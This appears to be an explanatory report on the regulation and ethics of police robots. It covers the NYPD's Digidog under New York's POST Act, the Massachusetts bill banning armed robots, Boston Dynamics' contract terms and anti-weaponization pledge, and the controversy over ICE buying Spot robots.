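Council members Ben Kallos and Vanessa Gibson introduced a bill on March 18, 2021, that would have barred the NYPD from using or threatening to use an armed robot. It would also have barred any use of a robot "substantially likely to cause death or serious physical injury", which would cover an improvised bomb like the one in Dallas. The bill does not appear to have become law.

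New York already had a disclosure law, the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020, which requires the NYPD to publish a draft use policy at least 90 days before it starts using a new surveillance technology. The public then has 45 days to comment. The police commissioner must consider the comments, but the act doesn't give the public or the City Council a veto. If the department only enhances a technology it already has, it can publish an addendum without inviting comments.

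The department never wrote a separate policy or addendum for the 2023 Digidogs. It argued that its policy on "situational awareness cameras", which had mentioned Digidog since April 2021, was enough. The Legal Aid Society complained to the inspector general, whose staff published their findings in May 2024. They concluded that a walking robot with an arm is more than a camera, that Digidog should have had a separate policy from the start, and that the new models' extra abilities needed at least an addendum.

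The NYPD's camera policy did not disclose Digidog's thermal camera, laser scanner or gas detector. It ruled out keeping the robot's video and sound but didn't mention other data. It also stated that there were no known safety issues, although Boston Dynamics' manuals warned of broken bones and amputated fingers, told users to keep people at least two meters away and advised against using the robot in homes. The NYPD had used Digidog inside a residence in July 2023. Boston Dynamics markets Spot to police for this kind of job, so the advice about homes was presumably meant for ordinary users, but the department should still have disclosed the risks.

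The NYPD's internal guide to Digidog, a page and a half long, banned arming the robot or using it for surveillance. The published policy of December 2023 left out the weapons ban, and the police hadn't told critics that they already had the rule many of them wanted. The published policy allowed only the chief of department to authorize Digidog, but the guide for the officers who operate it didn't include that rule. Officials acknowledged that they had no written safeguards specifically against misuse of the robot.

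Legal Aid Society's *NYPD Violated Surveillance Technology Rules* presents these findings as confirmation that the city broke the law. That is a fair reading, but the inspector general's staff admitted that the act gives no guidance on when similar technologies may share a policy, so they relied on the "most logical reading" of the law. They were firmer about the missing rules, writing that the camera policy did not satisfy the act.

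The department had rejected 14 of the 15 recommendations in the inspector general's first review, in 2022, but this time it agreed to a change. At a council hearing in February 2025, Deputy Commissioner Michael Gerber defended grouping technologies but promised a separate policy for Digidog, according to citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's compliance with POST Act and IUP grouping practices* (2025). The council then tightened the act, and the NYPD published the new policy in February 2026, five years after the Bronx video. The NYPD cited the "differing functionality" of its tactical robots, which was essentially the inspector general's argument.

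### The Massachusetts robotics bill

Massachusetts has come closer than New York to a law on robots and force. State Representative Lindsay Sabadosa and State Senator Michael Moore filed the first version in 2023. The current House version, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (H.5444, 2026), would criminalize making, selling, possessing or operating a robot or drone with a weapon, with at least 18 months in custody for a first offense. "Weapon" includes chemical irritants and projectiles as well as guns and explosives. The bill would also forbid anyone, including police, to use even an unarmed robot to physically restrain a person, and would let people sue over violations.

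The bill has a narrow exemption that would let police use an armed robot against explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Police could presumably blow open a door to reach a hostage, but they could not use the robot to kill the hostage-taker, so a killing like the one in Dallas would apparently be illegal. Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026) made the exemption sound wider, reporting that police could still use weaponized robots for bomb disposal "or imminent threats".

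The bill's requirements for warrants and quarterly public reports would apply only to robots that carry a weapon or a disrupter, the device a bomb squad uses to break open a suspected bomb. Representative Michael Day, who brought the bill to the House floor, described the warrant requirement more broadly, saying police would need a warrant to send in a robot wherever they would need one to enter in person. A Spot with only cameras and an arm would be subject to neither requirement, though ordinary constitutional rules would still apply to it, as Eells said. The bill would not give Crockford the general policy on police robots that the ACLU asked for in 2019.

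The bill would outlaw weapons that Boston Dynamics already forbids and would hardly affect the sale of unarmed robots to police, which may help explain why the company and the ACLU are on the same side. The ACLU of Massachusetts welcomed the 2023 version as protection for the public that would also bring "stability and predictability" to a new market. Boston Dynamics endorsed it in similar terms, and its lawyer Kelly Peterson testified for the Senate version in July 2025, according to The Robot Report.

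Police use of force is the more likely sticking point. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that both chambers of California's legislature unanimously passed a similar bill in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it would restrict the police too much.

The Massachusetts House passed its bill 155–1 on May 20, 2026, and it went to the Senate Committee on Ways and Means the next day. The Senate's own version had been there since September 2025. Formal sessions were due to end on July 31. *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (Healy, 2026) reported that new rules allow later formal sessions for bills in conference committees. A bill normally reaches a conference committee only after both chambers have passed a version. In early September, LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) still showed the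 May referral as the last action. On November 30, the EFF's *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026) said that Americans still had no laws protecting them from armed police robots.

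## What Boston Dynamics and Raibert count as acceptable use

Boston Dynamics lets police use Spot to inspect and observe dangerous places, but forbids them to use it to harm or intimidate people. Marc Raibert, then chief executive, showed an early example of permitted use in April 2019, when he played his video of Spot with the Massachusetts police at an event held by TechCrunch, a technology news site. He seems to have said little in public about police or weapons since then. Robert Playter had succeeded him by the time the company pledged in 2022 not to weaponize its robots, so the pledge and the company's later decisions are weak evidence of Raibert's own views.

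Michael Perry, the company's vice president for business development in 2019, told WBUR that police might send Spot to a chemical spill, toward a suspected bomb or into a hostage situation. He said the main interest was in collecting information where it was too dangerous to send a person, "but not actually physically interacting with the space". That description was already too narrow, since Raibert had shown Spot opening doors. Los Angeles police have since used the robot's arm to drag a rifle away from a suspect. Police may move objects with Spot, but the company still forbids them to hurt or threaten anyone with it.

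"Intimidate" is harder to apply than "harm". A 75-pound machine coming through the door will frighten many people, and a suspect may surrender partly for that reason. The company's contracts forbid only intentional intimidation, so officers who send Spot in to look around probably don't break the rule if they scare someone. The rule therefore doesn't address much of the anger in New York in 2021, because people found Digidog menacing whatever the officers intended.

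### The terms of lease and sale

In 2019 Boston Dynamics leased Spot to customers instead of selling it, partly, Perry said, so that it could choose who got a robot and take it back from anyone who violated the lease. By 2020 the company was selling Spots outright, and the Massachusetts State Police bought one that year. Because the company can't simply take back a robot it has sold, the sale contract relies on a different threat.

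The lease still works much as Perry described. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025), the company owns the robot throughout and may inspect it on ten days' notice. The customer must not use Spot as a weapon or in support of one, must not deliberately harm or intimidate people or animals with it, and must keep others from doing so. If the customer materially breaches the lease, or the company gets credible information that the customer intends to, the company may cancel the lease, demand the remaining rent and repossess the robot "wherever found, with or without legal process". The contract requires ten days' written notice before the company uses any of these remedies, but also allows repossession without notice.

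A buyer accepts the same ban under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025). The buyer owns the robot from delivery, but the company keeps ownership of the software and licenses it. If the buyer intentionally harms or intimidates someone with Spot, or uses it as a weapon, the license ends "automatically and immediately" and the company may disable some or all of the robot's functions. The buyer also loses the warranty and the contract's usual cap on damages. As written, the penalty is heavy, because Spot can't walk or balance without its software.

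The company would have to learn of the misuse before it could end the license. The sale terms let it use data logged by the robot to provide support and improve its products, but checking for misuse is not among the purposes listed in that clause. The license clause also doesn't specify how the company would disable a robot that police keep offline. If a department used Spot to kill someone, as Dallas police did with a bomb-disposal robot in 2016, the license would end only after the death.

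The company would also have to be willing to act against a paying customer. It promises on its ethics page to take "appropriate measures to mitigate that misuse" if customers use its products for harm. In 2026, WBUR asked Boston Dynamics what happens when a customer breaks the terms or the ethical principles, and the company did not respond, according to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass*, a republished WBUR story.

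Some of the other bans are so broad that the company can hardly mean them literally. A buyer's license also ends after "unstructured use" in a home or use for an "ultra-hazardous purpose". Those terms could cover a SWAT team searching a house for a gunman or a bomb squad sending Spot up to a suitcase, and Boston Dynamics advertises the robot for both jobs. The company presumably regards trained police work as structured and acceptably safe, but the loose wording lets it decide which customers are in breach.

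Both contracts also require American police customers to adopt a use policy for Spot and publish its provisions before the first robot arrives. The policy "should address issues such as privacy, surveillance, civil rights, and weaponization". Police must enroll in a basic safety and operating course, prepare a communications strategy about public use of the robot, and review that strategy with the company.

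This partly meets the demand for a written policy that Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts made in 2019. The requirement is modest, though, because the contracts list topics without setting any minimum protections. A department could apparently comply by announcing that it will keep all its video forever. Failure to publish a policy also does not automatically end a buyer's license. The NYPD's published policy of December 2023 left out the department's internal ban on arming Digidog, so it would have fallen short on weaponization if this clause already applied to the department's purchase.

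Crockford called the terms of service "just insufficient", and the current text mostly supports that criticism. Boston Dynamics can change the terms for the next customer. The sale terms also require the buyer to defend the company against claims over injuries from prohibited uses, which protects the company more than the injured person. Still, under these terms a police department that arms its Spot risks losing a robot worth several hundred thousand dollars, and in most of the country no statute on armed police robots would penalize the department.

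### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers published an open letter promising not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or support others in doing so. They wrote it after videos of people putting weapons on commercially available robots spread on social media, according to Contreras's *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* (2022). One reason they gave was a worry that armed robots would erode consumers' trust, Axios reported in *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022).

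The companies also asked other robot makers to join them and policymakers to prohibit misuse. The companies themselves promised to review customers' intended applications carefully "when possible". That qualification matters when a distributor resells the robot or police think of a new use years later.

The pledge leaves out most of what civil-liberties groups complain about. It does not restrict surveillance or rule out any type of customer. Because it covers only general-purpose robots, other companies remain free to build machines designed as weapons. It also does not settle whether a device that stuns or blinds people for a few seconds is a weapon, which became a practical question for Boston Dynamics in 2026.

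### The flash-bang deal

Boston Dynamics agreed that year to sell Spots to a police equipment supplier, then backed out. The plan involved fitting the robots with flash-bangs, grenades that disorient people with a bright flash and a loud bang. The news site Semafor broke the story, relying on former employees and a Boston Dynamics spokesperson, who declined to name the supplier.

According to one of the former employees, the company's internal ethics committee initially approved the sale after considering how the technology could make situations safer for police. When executives announced the deal and the committee's decision to staff, employees objected to the committee's reasoning. They feared that police would use the robots against protesters, and said Boston Dynamics could not control how officers used them after a sale. Several spoke up at a companywide meeting within days of the announcement,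 and the company dropped the sale shortly afterward.

The spokesperson confirmed that the sale had fallen through but gave a different reason, saying it risked "undermining our anti-weaponization pledge". She said the deal had barred police from using the robot for protest control. They would have used it only in "situations involving armed or barricaded suspects or hostages", where it could have released flash-bangs, smoke or an aerosolized mist.

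These accounts are compatible, since employees may have persuaded executives that the deal would make the pledge look empty. But the pledge was already nearly four years old when the ethics committee approved the sale and executives announced it, so the timing suggests that the staff's objections changed the executives' minds.

One of the former employees mentioned a case from about a decade earlier, unconnected with Boston Dynamics, in which a supposedly non-lethal flash-bang landed in a toddler's crib during a no-knock raid and critically injured the child. The committee could have approved the deal in good faith, because an operator watching Spot's video might see a crib that an officer at the door would miss. But officers might use flash-bangs more often if they no longer had to get close.

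Whatever its safety benefits, the plan is hard to reconcile with the company's standard terms, because a flash-bang is meant to stun someone nearby, which at least intimidates him and can easily harm him. The spokesperson did not call flash-bangs weapons, so the company could still decide differently about a similar device.

Semafor noted that the decision cost Boston Dynamics a new source of revenue when income from Spot was helping to pay for its humanoid robot. Police could still get such equipment elsewhere. The Canadian robot that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had already bought also deploys smoke bombs, according to contract records cited in Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025).

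### Four robots for immigration enforcement

In late August 2026, ICE disclosed plans to spend $1 million to $2 million on Spots and accessories. It intended to buy them without competitive bidding and have them delivered to Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia (Popa, 2026, *ICE wants a fleet of Boston Dynamics robot dogs*). In the planning document, ICE gave the purpose as "inspection, situational awareness, and hazard assessment" in places that might endanger staff.

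ICE signed the $1,304,296 order for four robots on September 25. Wriston and Chapin (2026) found the contract record and reported on it in *ICE buys $1.3 million in robot dogs from Connecticut company*. The seller is Radeco, a Boston Dynamics distributor in Plainfield, Connecticut, which modifies Spot and sells it as "Cerberus". The price per robot is about $326,000 with accessories, close to what police in Wichita and Seattle paid for theirs.

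The Cerberus has an arm, thermal cameras, long-range radio equipment and sensors for explosives and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Radeco's software can send the hazard readings to a smartphone mapping app that soldiers and police use to share locations. None of this equipment is a weapon, and it suits the jobs ICE described, such as checking suspicious packages and tunnels. *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (Terpstra, 2026) also gave tunnels at the southwestern border as an example. But Wriston and Chapin pointed out that other federal agencies have done most of the government's nuclear detection work, and that it was unclear why ICE's Office of Firearms and Tactical Programs, which ordered the robots, needed the full package.

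ICE and Boston Dynamics have tried to distance the purchase from deportations. A senior Homeland Security official told NBC News that ICE would not use the robots to make arrests, as Berkemeyer reported in The Daily Wire. ICE said the main user would be Homeland Security Investigations, its branch for cross-border crime, rather than the branch that detains and deports people. A Boston Dynamics spokesperson went further and denied that the robots would support detentions or deportations.

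The evidence doesn't fully support the spokesperson's claim. ICE said only that the investigators would "primarily" use the robots, and Boston Dynamics won't be present when agents decide where to send one. The boundary between the two branches is also less firm than it sounds. Homeland Security Investigations led the September 2025 raid on a Georgia site of Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, where agents detained 475 people, most of them South Korean.

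#### The employees' petition

In early September, before ICE signed the order, employees sent executives a petition that cited that raid and asked them to end the arrangement. International Business Times' *Hundreds of Boston Dynamics Workers Petition to Halt $1.3 Million Spot Robot* (2026) cites Boston Globe and WBUR reports of nearly 300 signatures, while Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) cites CNET's figure of more than 300. Either figure is about a fifth of the workforce. The company said nearly half of the signatures were anonymous, which makes them harder to check but is unsurprising when people are criticizing their employer.

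The signers wrote that they could not be proud of their work while a government agency that "brutalizes civilians", including some of their own colleagues, was using it. They also objected that the deal made the company look like a direct partner of ICE. Radeco is the seller, but that does little to answer this objection because Boston Dynamics is to provide technical support.

Amanda McMaster, the interim chief executive, replied in a letter to employees that the company stood by the sale. She wrote that its terms forbade customers to weaponize the robots or use them to harm or intimidate people, and that the sale fit the company's purpose of "ethically advancing intelligent machines in service of humanity". She asked employees to accept the decision even if they disagreed.

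McMaster's answer is consistent with the flash-bang decision if the company's rule is about what a robot carries and does. The Cerberus carries sensors, and ICE's stated uses are ones that Boston Dynamics has long promoted to bomb squads. But the employees objected to ICE as a customer. A ban on arming the robot doesn't address that objection, because agents could still use an unarmed Spot to find people hiding in a building, then arrest them, without breaking the company's terms.

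Boston Dynamics has promised not to work with anyone who violates privacy or civil rights laws, NHPR reported. McMaster's reply, as reported, did not address that standard. Critics of ICE say the agency does not meet it, and the WBUR story noted several fatal shootings by ICE agents and clashes with protesters. ICE's defenders would dispute the charge, and a manufacturer is poorly placed to judge who is right. But because the company adopted the standard, it owed its employees an explanation of why ICE met it.

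It is also unclear how directly the terms bind ICE. The standard sale contract applies to the customer named on Boston Dynamics' sales order, but ICE ordered from Radeco. McMaster's assurance depends on Radeco having passed on the same conditions, or on ICE having accepted them separately. Neither would be unusual, but the published details of the order don't show whether either happened.

#### Protests and the position in December

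Opponents outside the company also took up the issue. On September 19, protesters gathered outside Boston's Museum of Science with signs, speeches and songs, according to the photographer Humphries (2026). Organizers called another rally for October 20 at the company's headquarters in Waltham. In their notice, *Robodogs*, Anne Fabiny of the De-ICE Action Network said they would not let up until Boston Dynamics "terminates ICE's license". The sale terms provide for termination only after a breach.

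A public petition, *Boston Dynamics, Pull the Plug*, asks Massachusetts to rescind a $25 million tax credit it awarded the company. Its organizers warn that the robots can spy on innocent people, knock down doors and attack people with toxic irritants. The first fear is reasonable, since Spot is a mobile camera and the terms don't forbid surveillance. The other two are weaker, because Spot opens doors by turning the handle and the published description of the Cerberus doesn't mention an irritant sprayer, which the company's rules appear to forbid anyway. Will Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, stayed closer to what the robot can do in a statement quoted by FedScoop, saying that the last thing ICE needs is "a camera-equipped canine that can open doors".

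Rohit Prasad, a former Amazon executive, became chief executive on October 7 (Reuters, *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO*, 2026). Later that month, the company still maintained that the sale would go ahead. ICE's order ran until November 24. As of early December 2026, it was unclear whether the agency had received the four robots or published the use policy that Boston Dynamics' terms require before delivery.
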